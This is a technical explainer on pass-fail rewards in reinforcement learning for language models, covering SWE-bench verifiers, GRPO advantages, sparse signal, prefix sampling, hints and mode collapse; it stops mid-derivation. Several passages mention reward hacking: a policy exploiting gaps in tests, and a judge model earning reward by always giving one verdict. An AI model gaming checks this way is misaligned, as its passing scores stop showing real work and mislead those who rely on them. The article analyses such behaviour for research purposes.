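# Pass-Fail Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: Sparse Signal, Pairwise Alternatives and Reward Hacking

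## What a pass-fail reward is and where it enters training

A pass-fail reward is a training signal with two possible values. A model attempts a task, and an automatic check called the verifier gives the attempt 1 if the final result passes and 0 if it fails. For a mathematics problem, the verifier can be a line of code that compares the final number with the known answer. For a programming problem, it is usually a suite of tests. Developers use pass-fail rewards in reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a model learns from its own scored attempts instead of copying worked examples. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt. Training shifts that distribution towards answers that score well.

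Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method of training language models, scores each answer with a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons to give answers a numerical score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works in much the same way but replaces the reward model with a checking function, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully this way, and the rest of the industry soon followed. A pass-fail check costs much less than a human grader, can score thousands of answers unattended, and relates to something people want, such as a program that works. A learned reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to find answers that score well without being good. Kazakov and Javat (2026),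 in *Structure Over Scale*, list avoiding that risk as an advantage of verifiable rewards. But tests also have gaps, and a policy can learn to exploit them. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task.

### One software issue, four attempts

Software repair illustrates the whole training loop. `kernS`, a function in the Python mathematics library sympy, crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it reads the variable `kern` before it has been set. A user reports this on GitHub. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a training task as the repository in its initial state, the text of the issue, and an executable verifier. The policy, acting as an agent, searches the repository, opens files, edits code, runs commands, and finally submits a patch, which is a set of code changes meant to resolve the issue.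 One complete attempt, from prompt to patch, is a rollout. Wu and colleagues allow up to 40 steps per rollout in training, and each rollout receives a single reward of 0 or 1.

The verifier runs two sets of tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes them, using the `kernS` issue as an example of a sound task. The `FAIL_TO_PASS` tests come with the developers' own fix, and they fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. For the `kernS` issue, one line added to the tests requires that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` return the expression `2*x/(x-1)`. The `PASS_TO_PASS` tests pass both before and after the fix, and they catch a patch that breaks something else in the project. A patch has to pass every test in both sets, and the agent sees none of them.

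The `kernS` issue belongs to SWE-bench, a benchmark of resolved GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python repositories. SWE-bench Verified is the human-checked part of it. 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI removed 68.3% of them and settled on 500. The screeners' most common complaint, raised about 61.1% of the tasks, was that the tests might reject a valid solution. In one task from the scikit-learn library, the hidden test required a deprecation warning in an exact wording that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a reasonable patch would fail. Rejecting a valid patch like this is a false fail, and accepting a wrong one is a false pass. Both put errors into the reward. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Researchers, including Wu and colleagues, still report scores on it, so it appears in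 much of the evidence on this subject.

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the `kernS` bug. The first edits the wrong file. The second suppresses the error, so that `kernS` returns nothing. The third fixes the crash on the reported input but breaks a different input that used to work. The fourth gives `kern` a value before the code reads it, and all the tests pass. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The third attempt came much closer than the first, but both get the same reward.

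Together AI's 2025 account of its coding agent DeepSWE describes a reward of 1 for a patch that passes a selected sample of both kinds of test within five minutes, and 0 if any test fails or the time runs out. Each training round ran eight rollouts on each of 64 issues, which required 512 separate containers running in parallel. Comparing two numbers takes almost no compute, but running a project's tests requires a working copy of the project. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the patch-judging model R4P, reports that building the environment for one issue takes about seven minutes of human work, even with a language model's help. It adds that a time limit can fail good patches whose test suites are slow. Many issues also have no tests to run. Only 28.11% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that passed the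 paper's quality filters came with tests, and all of those pull requests were from Python projects with at least 500 stars on GitHub.

Developers accept these drawbacks because the alternatives are less faithful measures of success. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a 2026 survey, recommends test execution as the main reward wherever a repository has tests, with similarity to a reference patch or learned preferences only as supplements. *CodeLift* (2026), which proposes a finer reward, describes rewarding a patch only if it passes every test as a standard recipe for training software agents.

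### From four scores to one update

A score by itself changes nothing. An algorithm has to turn it into a change in the policy's parameters, the numbers that fix how the model behaves. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy wrote in a rollout, one can compute the direction in which to move the parameters so that this token becomes more probable. A policy-gradient method multiplies that direction by the advantage, a number that measures how much better the rollout scored than some baseline, and then averages over rollouts. In symbols:

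∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, J for the expected reward, π for the policy, aₜ for the token at step t, sₜ for everything before it, and Aₜ for the advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero has no effect on it.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward lets failed attempts contribute to the update. If the raw reward were used as the advantage, the three failed attempts at `kernS` would each have an advantage of zero, and only the passing attempt would change the policy. With a baseline subtracted, the failures also move the policy away from what they did. As Lambert notes, a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the estimate far less noisy.

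Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026) lists as a dominant approach for this kind of task, takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task. For K rollouts of one issue, with rewards r₁ to r_K:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all K rewards) / (standard deviation of all K rewards)

In practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The older method PPO trains a second network to predict the baseline, and GRPO saves the memory which that network would take up. A close relative, the leave-one-out advantage, skips the division and compares each rollout only with its companions:

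Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the other K − 1 rollouts)

For the four `kernS` attempts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Under GRPO, the rollout that passed gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Under leave-one-out, each rollout's baseline is the mean reward of the other three. That baseline is 0 for the pass, which gets an advantage of 1, and 1/3 for each failure, which gets −1/3.

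| Rollout | Reward | GRPO advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that passed | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Each of the three that failed | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

In this group, the two methods' advantages differ only in scale. In both, the pass counts three times as much as any single failure, and the four advantages sum to zero. The difference matters when a batch contains several issues, because the ratio between the methods changes from group to group. With two passes out of four, GRPO gives advantages of plus and minus 1 and leave-one-out gives plus and minus 0.67, a ratio of 1.5. With a single pass the ratio was 1.73, and in a group of eight with one pass it rises to 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shifts weight towards issues that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves. Lambert describes this as a bias that some researchers remove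 by dropping the division. Dropping it puts less weight on hard problems where only one attempt in many succeeds, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

Small choices in the formula can matter more than they seem to. *FC-SWE* (2026), for instance, uses a hybrid as its comparison method. The hybrid divides the leave-one-out difference by the standard deviation of the other rollouts, and skips the division when that deviation is zero. In the `kernS` group, the pass stays at 1 but each failure moves to about −0.71 (with the standard deviation computed as above), so the failures together now outweigh the pass.

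GRPO and leave-one-out both give every token in a rollout the same advantage, so the pointless file searches in the successful attempt gain probability along with the edit that fixed the bug. Both also give every attempt zero advantage if all four fail or all four pass, so the issue contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

### Three uses of the same outcome

So far the 0 or 1 has been the reward for a model that writes patches. The same test result can enter training in two other places, and inconsistent terminology makes these uses easy to confuse. Together AI calls its DeepSWE rule a "sparse Outcome Reward Model", although the rule involves no trained model. Lambert uses "outcome reward model" to mean a trained model that predicts whether an answer is correct, though he acknowledges that the literature has used the term in more than one way.

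Developers train such a predictor differently from a patch writer. They collect patches, run the tests once, and store each outcome as a label. The reward model then learns to predict the label from the issue and the patch by ordinary supervised learning, so its error is large when it gives a high probability of correctness to a patch that failed. The 0 or 1 serves as the correct answer, and the reward model gets no reward for exploring. Developers can train on each patch's label separately, or they can pair a correct patch with an incorrect one and train on the comparison. For pairs they usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one item beats another depends on the difference between their scores. Developers also train some verifiers for software agents this way. These verifiers read the agent's whole rollout and learn to raise the probability of the correct word,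 YES or NO.

The remaining use is again in reinforcement learning, but the model being trained is a judge. It reads an issue and a patch, reasons in writing, and gives a verdict. It earns 1 if the verdict matches the stored test result and 0 if it does not. The reward depends on the accuracy of the verdict, so a judge earns 1 for calling a broken patch broken, even though the model that wrote the patch would have earned 0.

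The judge also has only two verdicts to choose from, so it can often earn the reward by always giving the same one. The patch writer lacks this shortcut because no single patch fixes half of all software issues. Of the 14,628 patches that Xu and colleagues sampled for training R4P, only about 30% were correct, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have been right about 70% of the time. They discarded some of the incorrect patches to even out the labels, but even on a perfectly balanced set, a constant verdict earns a reward of 1 half the time.

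In practice these uses are combined, which adds to the confusion. A judge's verdicts can replace the tests as the reward for a patch writer, and Xu and colleagues trained a small coding agent this way.

### The claims about a sparse outcome space

The R4P paper criticizes pass-fail outcomes under the label "sparsity of outcome space". Xu and colleagues argue that because a verdict on a patch can only be pass or fail, the training signal for a reward model is very sparse, and the mapping from an issue and a patch to a label is hard to learn. They add that many different patches can solve the same issue "without a dense, relative relationship between each other", and conclude that this rules out dense training objectives such as the Bradley-Terry model. They report that plain supervised training on the two labels does little for open-source models. They also claim that "the binary outcome reward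 is very easy to hack, making the training unstable."

These sentences are all about models that evaluate patches. The remarks on sparse labels, Bradley-Terry and supervised training concern fitting a reward model, and the sentence on hacking concerns rewarding a judge. Xu and colleagues later tie the hacking risk to "simple binary classification tasks", which is consistent with the shortcut of always giving the same verdict. They are more positive about 0-or-1 rewards for models that produce answers, and write in the same paper that these rewards have proved effective in mathematics and coding. They also expect models that write patches to hack their rewards, but they attribute this to tests that miss edge cases, a problem that would remain even if the reward had more than two values.

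The passage is not a finding about pass-fail rewards in general, so the later sections examine how far each claim holds for the patch writer. Some of the argument clearly does not transfer as it stands. GRPO can update the model without ranking correct patches against each other, because they all earn 1. The patch writer can also submit any change to any file, so only its score is binary, not its output. The concern about sparsity applies more readily, since a rollout of 40 steps still receives a single 0 or 1.

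## How much a model can learn from one pass or fail

A single pass or fail gives more information when it is harder to predict. If a policy fails a certain software issue 99 times in 100, one more failure adds almost no information. The result is hardest to predict when the policy passes half the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this idea in four measures, all of which peak at a pass rate of one half.

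### Four measures of the signal

Reward entropy is the average information in one verdict, counted in bits. For a task with pass rate p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The slope of this curve is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive when p is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. A verdict therefore carries the most information, one bit, when p = 0.5.

A second measure concerns whole groups. A group of rollouts of the same task is mixed if it contains both passes and failures, and uniform if every rollout got the same reward. Only mixed groups train the policy, since all advantages in a uniform group are zero. N independent rollouts all pass with probability pᴺ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which leaves

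P(mixed) = 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

The slope here is N[(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ − pᴺ⁻¹], which also changes from positive to negative at one half. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* that for very small p the probability itself is roughly Np. So on a hard task, doubling the group size roughly doubles the chance of getting a success.

The other two measures describe a group after the verdicts are in, when k of the N rollouts have passed. Under the leave-one-out rule, each pass has an advantage of (N − k)/(N − 1) and each failure one of −k/(N − 1). Zhu and colleagues average the squares of these advantages over the group and call the result the advantage energy:

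[k(N − k)² + (N − k)k²] / [N(N − 1)²] = k(N − k)/(N − 1)²

They also count the pairs of one pass and one failure, of which there are k(N − k). Since k(N − k) = N²/4 − (k − N/2)², both quantities peak when half the group passes. A group of eight with four passes has 16 such pairs and an energy of 16/49. The number of pairs falls to 15 with three or five passes, 12 with two or six, and 7 with one or seven.

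The table gives the expected values before sampling for groups of eight. The expected number of pairs is N(N − 1)p(1 − p), where N is the group size and p is the pass rate. A pass rate of 1 − p gives the same values as a pass rate of p.

| Pass rate p | Bits per rollout | Chance that the group is mixed | Expected pass-fail pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 8% | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 34% | 2.7 |
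| 0.125 | 0.54 | 66% | 6.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 90% | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 99% | 14.0 |

The agreement between the four measures is weaker evidence than it seems. The energy is the pair count divided by a constant, and all four measures must peak at one half because each has a single peak and treats passes and failures symmetrically. The energy formula also depends on the choice of advantage. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives every mixed group the same average squared advantage, whatever k is.

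The entropy of a pass-fail reward limits how much any algorithm can learn, on average, from one verdict about which answers are correct. At a pass rate of 1%, eight rollouts together yield at most about 0.65 bits on average. At that rate, a failure carries about 0.014 bits and a pass about 6.6, so the information gained depends almost entirely on whether any of the rollouts pass.

The one-bit ceiling applies to the information in the reward, and a policy can learn much more or much less than that ceiling suggests. One pass can raise the probability of a complete working strategy that the policy already had but seldom used, because the policy itself wrote the successful rollout. But a full bit achieves little if the update credits the wrong tokens. Zhu and colleagues present a pass rate of one half as the point where the reward contributes most to an update, but they deny that it determines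 the size of the gradient or that a good curriculum should keep every task there.

### One verdict for thousands of tokens

In their software runs, Zhu and colleagues let the smaller model write up to 32,768 tokens over 50 steps, and the larger one up to 65,536 tokens over 100 steps. The pass or fail result still provides at most one bit of information per rollout. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so if a rollout finds the right file and reproduces the bug but fails because of a typing error in the patch, training lowers the probability of all three actions. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning from Failures* that this kind of training penalises a slip in the last line as heavily as a fundamental error, and gives no credit for the correct steps in a failed attempt.

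Averaging can solve this problem, but it takes many rollouts. Under the leave-one-out rule, the expected advantage of rollouts that contain a given step equals their pass rate minus the overall pass rate. A pointless file search that is equally common in passing and failing rollouts has an expected advantage of zero, so its positive and negative advantages cancel out over many rollouts. Suppose that starting by reproducing the bug raises the pass rate from 25% to 35%. The expected advantage is then 0.10, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.48. It takes about 23 rollouts with that step for the standard error of the average to fall to 0.10, and several times as many for the effect to stand out clearly from the noise. A long rollout contains dozens of such steps, and their effects all have to be estimated from the same pass-fail results.

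### When a single final bit is enough

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, give conditions under which a learner can succeed with nothing but a verdict at the end. Their learner takes a fixed number of actions in an environment with finitely many states and actions, and then receives a single 0 or 1. A list of numbers φ(τ), called features, describes each trajectory τ, the full sequence of states and actions. The learner knows how to compute the features. The chance of a 1 is

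P(1 | τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(τ)))

where w is a list of weights that the learner does not know. After each episode the learner re-estimates w from all past trajectories and verdicts. It then follows the policy that would do best if every uncertain estimate turned out in its favour, which pushes it towards things it has rarely tried.

The standard measure is regret, which is how many fewer successes the learner is expected to have than the best possible policy. Chatterji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret over n episodes grows no faster than about √n, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the problem. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and quadrupling the number of episodes halves its bound.

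The proof works because trajectories share features, so a verdict on one gives information about others. Without shared features, learning can be like opening a combination lock. If a lock with ten dials of ten digits opens for exactly one setting, each failed attempt rules out one possibility in ten billion, and no algorithm can do much better than trying them all. The bound accounts for this difficulty with a factor √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(q(1 − q)) over all trajectories and all permitted weights, and q is the trajectory's chance of a 1. This expression is 4 when q is 50% and about 101 when q is 1%. If a test suite always gives the same patch the same verdict, q is 0 or 1. The model can only approach those values with very large weights, and κ grows exponentially with the size of the weights.

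Finding the optimistic policy can also be computationally intractable. Chatterji and colleagues obtain an efficient algorithm only by also assuming that the features add up over the steps of a trajectory and that some policy can reach every direction in feature space. Language models trained with GRPO can't be shown to meet any of these conditions. They aren't given the relevant features, and they explore only by sampling from their current distribution. Pretraining compensates by giving the policy a pass rate above zero on many tasks and making the probabilities of related answers rise and fall together. Where the starting pass rate is practically zero, the problem is much closer to the combination lock.

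### How much of the training goes to waste

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, on 200 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, with four rollouts per group. The reward was 0 for 83% of the responses, and 74% of the groups had no advantage because all four responses earned the same reward. The average reward stayed close to zero for roughly the first 600 steps. If every task had had the same 17% pass rate throughout, only about 48% of the groups would have had identical rewards. The successes must therefore have clustered in certain tasks or later in the run, so an average pass rate can overstate how many groups provide a learning signal.

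Training larger models on real repositories wastes a similar share of rollouts. Zhu and colleagues trained two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, on batches of 64 software tasks with eight rollouts each. In the baseline runs, an average of 25.9 groups per batch (40%) were usable for the 14B model and 30.9 (48%) for the 32B model. At the 14B model's rate, about 300 of the 512 rollouts in every batch had no effect on the policy, and one training step took nearly 27 minutes on 32 B200 processors. Many of the mixed groups were also lopsided. In a mathematics run with a 4B model, which has more detailed records, 51.3% of the baseline's groups were uniform and only 18.6% had between three and five passes out of eight.

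### Discarding, replaying and pooling

The simplest response is to drop uniform groups before the update, which reduces the compute needed for the update but doesn't recover the compute already spent on rollouts. Dynamic sampling, a feature of the widely used training recipe DAPO, also keeps drawing new tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups. At the 14B model's baseline rate, that would take about 2.5 times as many groups. The policy still gets no training signal from tasks it never solves, since dynamic sampling discards them each time they come up.

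It is doubtful that the extra rollouts are worth the compute. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and DAPO using the same total number of rollouts on mathematics problems. Over six mathematics benchmarks, an 8B model averaged 49.0% with GRPO and 46.6% with DAPO, and a 1.7B model averaged 26.6% and 25.8%. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, DAPO was ahead by about four points at both sizes. Filling each batch with mixed groups makes each update better, but it also means fewer updates when the total number of rollouts is fixed.

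Prefix Sampling, which Zhu and colleagues base on their analysis, changes where rollouts begin. The trainer discards groups with zero or eight passes and trains on all the others as usual. If only one or two rollouts passed, it also saves a passing one, replays its opening steps and has the current policy make new attempts from that point, which raises the pass rate. If six or seven passed, the trainer replays the opening of a failing rollout instead, and the policy has to recover from a bad start made by an earlier version of itself. For a software agent, the trainer runs the saved actions through the real environment again to restore the edited files, command outputs and conversation. The update uses only the newly written tokens, because otherwise the old actions would be credited or blamed for a new result.

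A controller sets the length of the replayed part separately for groups with one, two, six and seven passes. The length starts at half the saved rollout, and the controller keeps a running average of the new attempts' pass rate. When that average is more than three percentage points from 50%, the controller lengthens or shortens the replay by 5% of the rollout.

| Model and method | Best score on SWE-bench Verified | Step of best score | Hours to match the baseline's best | Usable groups per 64 |
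|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, baseline | 27.4% | 300 | 133.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, Prefix Sampling | 29.5% | 220 | 66.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, baseline | 42.6% | 410 | 268.0 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, Prefix Sampling | 42.2% | 290 | 172.9 | 39.8 |

Measured in hours, the speedups are 2.01 and 1.55 times. Part of this comes from steps that are 10 to 14% faster, since replaying saved actions is quicker than generating new ones. The 32B model saved time but did not score higher. Its best score was slightly below the baseline's, and Zhu and colleagues count the two as equal because the gap is within the variation between evaluations. They also report a lead of 5.4 points at step 290, but the baseline was still improving then and later caught up.

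These results are promising, but the comparison is narrow. Each score averages eight evaluations of one checkpoint, so it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ. The baseline already drops uniform groups, but Zhu and colleagues did not compare their method with dynamic sampling or hints. Prefix Sampling also requires at least one success to copy, so it can't help with a task that has no passes in eight attempts.

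In the mathematics run with the 4B model, the controller kept the average pass rate of new attempts after replay within 1.5 points of the 50% target for all four kinds of group. But many individual groups were still almost certain to fail or almost certain to pass. If every group's true pass rate had been one half, about 71% of groups would have had three to five passes, and fewer than 1% would have had all passes or all failures. The actual shares were 29.1% and 26.8%. Balance also seems to matter beyond the number of usable groups. A version that always replayed half the rollout kept more usable groups per batch than the controlled version (85.1 against 80.2 out of 128), but it took 131 steps to reach its peak, compared with 110 for the controlled version and 211 for the baseline. A version without the handicaps for easy tasks took 186 steps, so a good part of the gain came from practice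 at recovering from bad starts.

Ren and colleagues also reuse the policy's own failures, putting a whole failed attempt into the prompt and asking for a corrected one. The verifier marks the correction as usual, apart from an extra penalty when the policy turns a correct attempt into a wrong one. This partly solves the credit problem. An attempt with a slip in the last line is easier to correct than one built on a false idea, so the two now lead to different pass rates even though both earned 0. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4% with the corrections and 59.8% with plain GRPO. The corrections double the number of rollouts, but GRPO with twice as many rollouts per problem reached only 61.1%. The method needs no outside solutions, but it favours problems of middling difficulty and so does little for those the policy always fails.

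Kim and colleagues leave the rollouts alone and change the estimate of the pass rate. GRPO estimates it from the current group only, and with eight rollouts that estimate is noisy. Their method keeps two running counts for each problem, α for passes and β for failures, both starting at 1. When the problem comes up again and S of N rollouts pass, the counts become

α ← λα + S
β ← λβ + N − S

The pass-rate estimate is p̂ = α/(α + β). The discount λ, between 0 and 1, gives old results less weight as the policy changes. The advantage is (r − p̂)/√(p̂(1 − p̂)).

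If λ = 0.5 and two of eight rollouts on a problem pass the first time, the counts become 2.5 and 6.5, and the estimate is 0.28. If all eight fail the next time, the counts become 1.25 and 11.25, and the estimate drops to 0.10. Plain GRPO would learn nothing from this second group, but with this estimate each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.10)/0.30, or about −0.33. The estimate is biased towards the past, but its variance in the second round is about 41% of what it would be without the history.

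The method needs no extra rollouts and almost no memory, but it only begins to help when training returns to the same problems. With equal rollouts, it beat GRPO by 2.3 points on the 8B model and 3.4 on the 1.7B model across the six mathematics benchmarks. Kim and colleagues chose λ by comparing results on those same benchmarks, which inflates the figures a little. Without any discount (λ = 1), the smaller model did slightly worse than with GRPO, presumably because its pass rates changed too quickly for old results to be useful.

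### Tasks the policy never solves

Pooling past results gives all-fail groups a non-zero advantage, but if no rollout ever passes, the expected gradient is still zero. In the example with λ = 0.5, a problem that never yields a pass gives each failure an advantage of −0.24 the first time, −0.14 the second and −0.09 the third. Each time, every possible rollout gets the same negative advantage, which acts as a constant baseline and so doesn't change the expected gradient. A single update moves the policy away from the failures it sampled, but these changes average out to zero. Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, similarly argues that repairing an all-fail group without a success can only move probability away from the observed failures, not towards a solution. Finer rewards within all-fail groups can also provide a learning signal, but the reward is then no longer strictly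 pass-fail.

Keeping that rule requires a successful attempt. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints. Whenever all eight attempts at a problem fail, this model receives the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and generates four hints. The policy makes eight new attempts with each valid hint, and the best hinted group replaces the failed one in the update. The policy gets no hints at test time.

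A hint that gives away the crucial step will produce passes without teaching the policy to manage alone. Xia and colleagues therefore measure how strongly a correct rollout τ relies on the hint h to the question q:

ρ(τ) = log π(τ | q, h) − log π(τ | q)

If ρ̄ is the average over correct hinted rollouts, p_h the pass rate with the hint and p the pass rate without it, they show that ρ̄ equals log(p_h/p) plus a term that measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions. That term is never negative, so

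p ≥ p_h · exp(−ρ̄)

With a hinted pass rate of 50% and an average reliance of 2, the policy must already have a pass rate of at least 7% without the hint. This bound describes the current policy, so it does not prove that training on hinted rollouts will improve unhinted ones. In practice, the hint writer's reward is the mixed-group probability multiplied by exp(−ρ̄/0.3), with ρ̄ divided by the rollout length. For a rollout of 1,000 tokens, a reliance of 0.01 per token therefore lowers the reward by only about 3%, while the bound, which uses the full sum of 10, guarantees an unhinted pass rate barely above zero.

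The case for the reliance penalty therefore rests on experiments. On six mathematics benchmarks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 21.9% with GRPO, 23.7% with hints trained only to produce mixed groups, and 24.6% with the reliance penalty added. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the averages were 41.1%, 42.7% and 44.2%. On two benchmarks outside mathematics, the version with the penalty beat GRPO by an average of 2.2 points on the Llama model and 3.6 on the Qwen model. The penalty also changed the hints. For a problem about the path of an intersection point, the hint writer trained with the penalty suggested in 18 words introducing a parameter and then eliminating it, and 13% of attempts passed. The writer trained without the penalty set up the coordinates and equations in 108 words, and 38% passed. With the hints and penalty, each training step took about 3.8 times as long as with GRPO on the Llama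 model and 2.6 times as long on the Qwen model. Each method ran for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show what GRPO would have achieved with the same computing time.

Ding provides the help through temporary extra weights instead of the prompt. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the trainer attaches a small set of weights (a LoRA adapter), fits it briefly to the worked solutions of the failed problems, and samples 16 more attempts. Any successes replace failed attempts in the group. The trainer then updates only the original model and discards the adapter. Across five runs with a 1.5B model, this turned 4,680 of 10,864 all-fail groups (about 43%) into mixed ones. Only 5.8% of the new attempts passed, but one success is enough to give a group a signal. The best scores, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and several numbers of allowed attempts, rose from 56.1%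 to 59.9%.

Some of those 43% would have become mixed even without the adapter. If a problem's true pass rate is 3%, all 16 attempts fail about 61% of the time, and the next 16 then have a 39% chance of including at least one pass. Ding's baseline did not include a second round of sampling, so the experiment does not separate the adapter's effect from the effect of trying again.

Both methods need worked solutions, and the original experiments trained only on mathematics problems. SWE-bench-style software issues come with something comparable, the developers' own fix. But four hints with eight attempts each would require up to 32 more agent runs for every failed group, and each run would need its own working copy of the project.

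## What happens when many different solutions are correct

A software issue becomes easier to learn from when more patches can resolve it. Suppose the policy writes each of five patches 2% of the time. If the tests accept only one of the five, a group of eight rollouts has about a 15% chance of containing both a pass and a failure. If the tests accept all five, the pass rate is 10% and that chance rises to 57%. Pass-fail labels don't rank correct patches against each other, as Xu and colleagues point out, but this doesn't make a pass harder to find.

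A pass-fail reward gives every passing patch the same score. Since many passing patches differ only in details such as variable names, researchers group correct answers into solution modes, classes of answers that solve the task in essentially the same way. The reward does not specify how the policy should divide its probability among these modes. In practice, training often concentrates the probability on very few of them, which researchers call mode collapse.

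### Any mixture of correct answers earns the maximum

For a single task, the expected reward J is the total probability that the policy gives to correct answers. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever wrong answers have zero probability, however the policy divides its probability among the correct ones. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) illustrates this with five possible answers, the first three of them correct. The base model (before reinforcement learning) gives the five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A policy that always gives the first answer has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that gives each of the three correct answers a third of the time. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the same point and notes that it also applies to GRPO, because all passing rollouts in a group get the same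 advantage.

A penalty for moving away from the base model breaks the tie. With a for the base model and β for the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes

J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ a), where KL(π ‖ a) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/a(y))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the policy puts probability on answers that the base model seldom gave. The distribution that maximises this objective is proportional to

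a(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The probability of every correct answer is multiplied by the same factor, so the correct answers keep their relative proportions. As β approaches zero, the probability of the wrong answers falls to zero and the policy becomes the base model conditioned on correctness, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Running the base model and discarding every wrong answer would produce samples from it. In the example, the filtered model gives the three correct answers probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Its divergence from the base model is log 2, or 0.69, the lowest possible for a policy that is always correct. A policy that always gives the first answer has a divergence of log 10, or 2.30.

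This result assumes that the policy can represent the filtered model. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple verifiers, no model that writes one token at a time, as language models do, can match the filtered distribution. In those cases, training has to compare imperfect policies. The table shows two of them beside the filtered model and the single-answer policy. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

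| Policy | Probabilities of the five answers | Pass rate | Distance from filtered model | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Varied | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.22 |
| Single answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.30 |

The concentrated policy has a pass rate 0.05 higher than the varied policy's and a penalty 0.78β larger. It therefore scores higher when β is below about 0.064, even though it has lost most of the base model's variety. When β is below about 0.038, even the single-answer policy scores higher than the varied one.

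Dymetman also trains a tiny model that generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts the nine sequences, out of 27, whose first and last tokens match. Each token depends only on the one before it, so the model can't use the first token directly when it generates the last. With β = 0.2, training puts 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. With β = 0.1, training puts 97% on 000 alone. Fitting the same model directly to the filtered distribution brings it much closer to that distribution, but its outputs then pass only 39% of the time.

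The model's limited view explains only part of this collapse. A model of this kind that always passes can use at most three sequences, because the middle token has to identify the first. But it could divide its probability among all three, which would be just as correct and closer to the base model. The collapse from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that training took. Dymetman finds that a model that sees both earlier tokens and can represent the filtered distribution exactly still collapses when β is small, though much less if training starts from a solution found with a larger β. Some recent training recipes drop the penalty altogether, and then the path alone determines which of the equally good end points the policy reaches.

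### The more frequent correct answer gains more

A simple model shows why this path favours answers that are already common. Give each answer i a score zᵢ, and let its probability πᵢ be exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all such terms. This is a softmax policy. The expected gradient on each score is

∂J/∂zᵢ = πᵢ(rᵢ − J)

If a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and a wrong one 0.60, the pass rate J is 0.40. The gradients are 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 for the first correct answer, 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 for the second, and 0.60 × (−0.40) = −0.24 for the wrong one. Both correct answers' scores rise, but the more frequent one's rises three times as fast. This difference doesn't come from sampling noise, so larger groups of rollouts don't remove it.

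If training follows this gradient in small steps, the sum of the scores stays constant, and so does exp(−z₂) − exp(−z₁) for the two correct answers. Those two facts fix the whole path:

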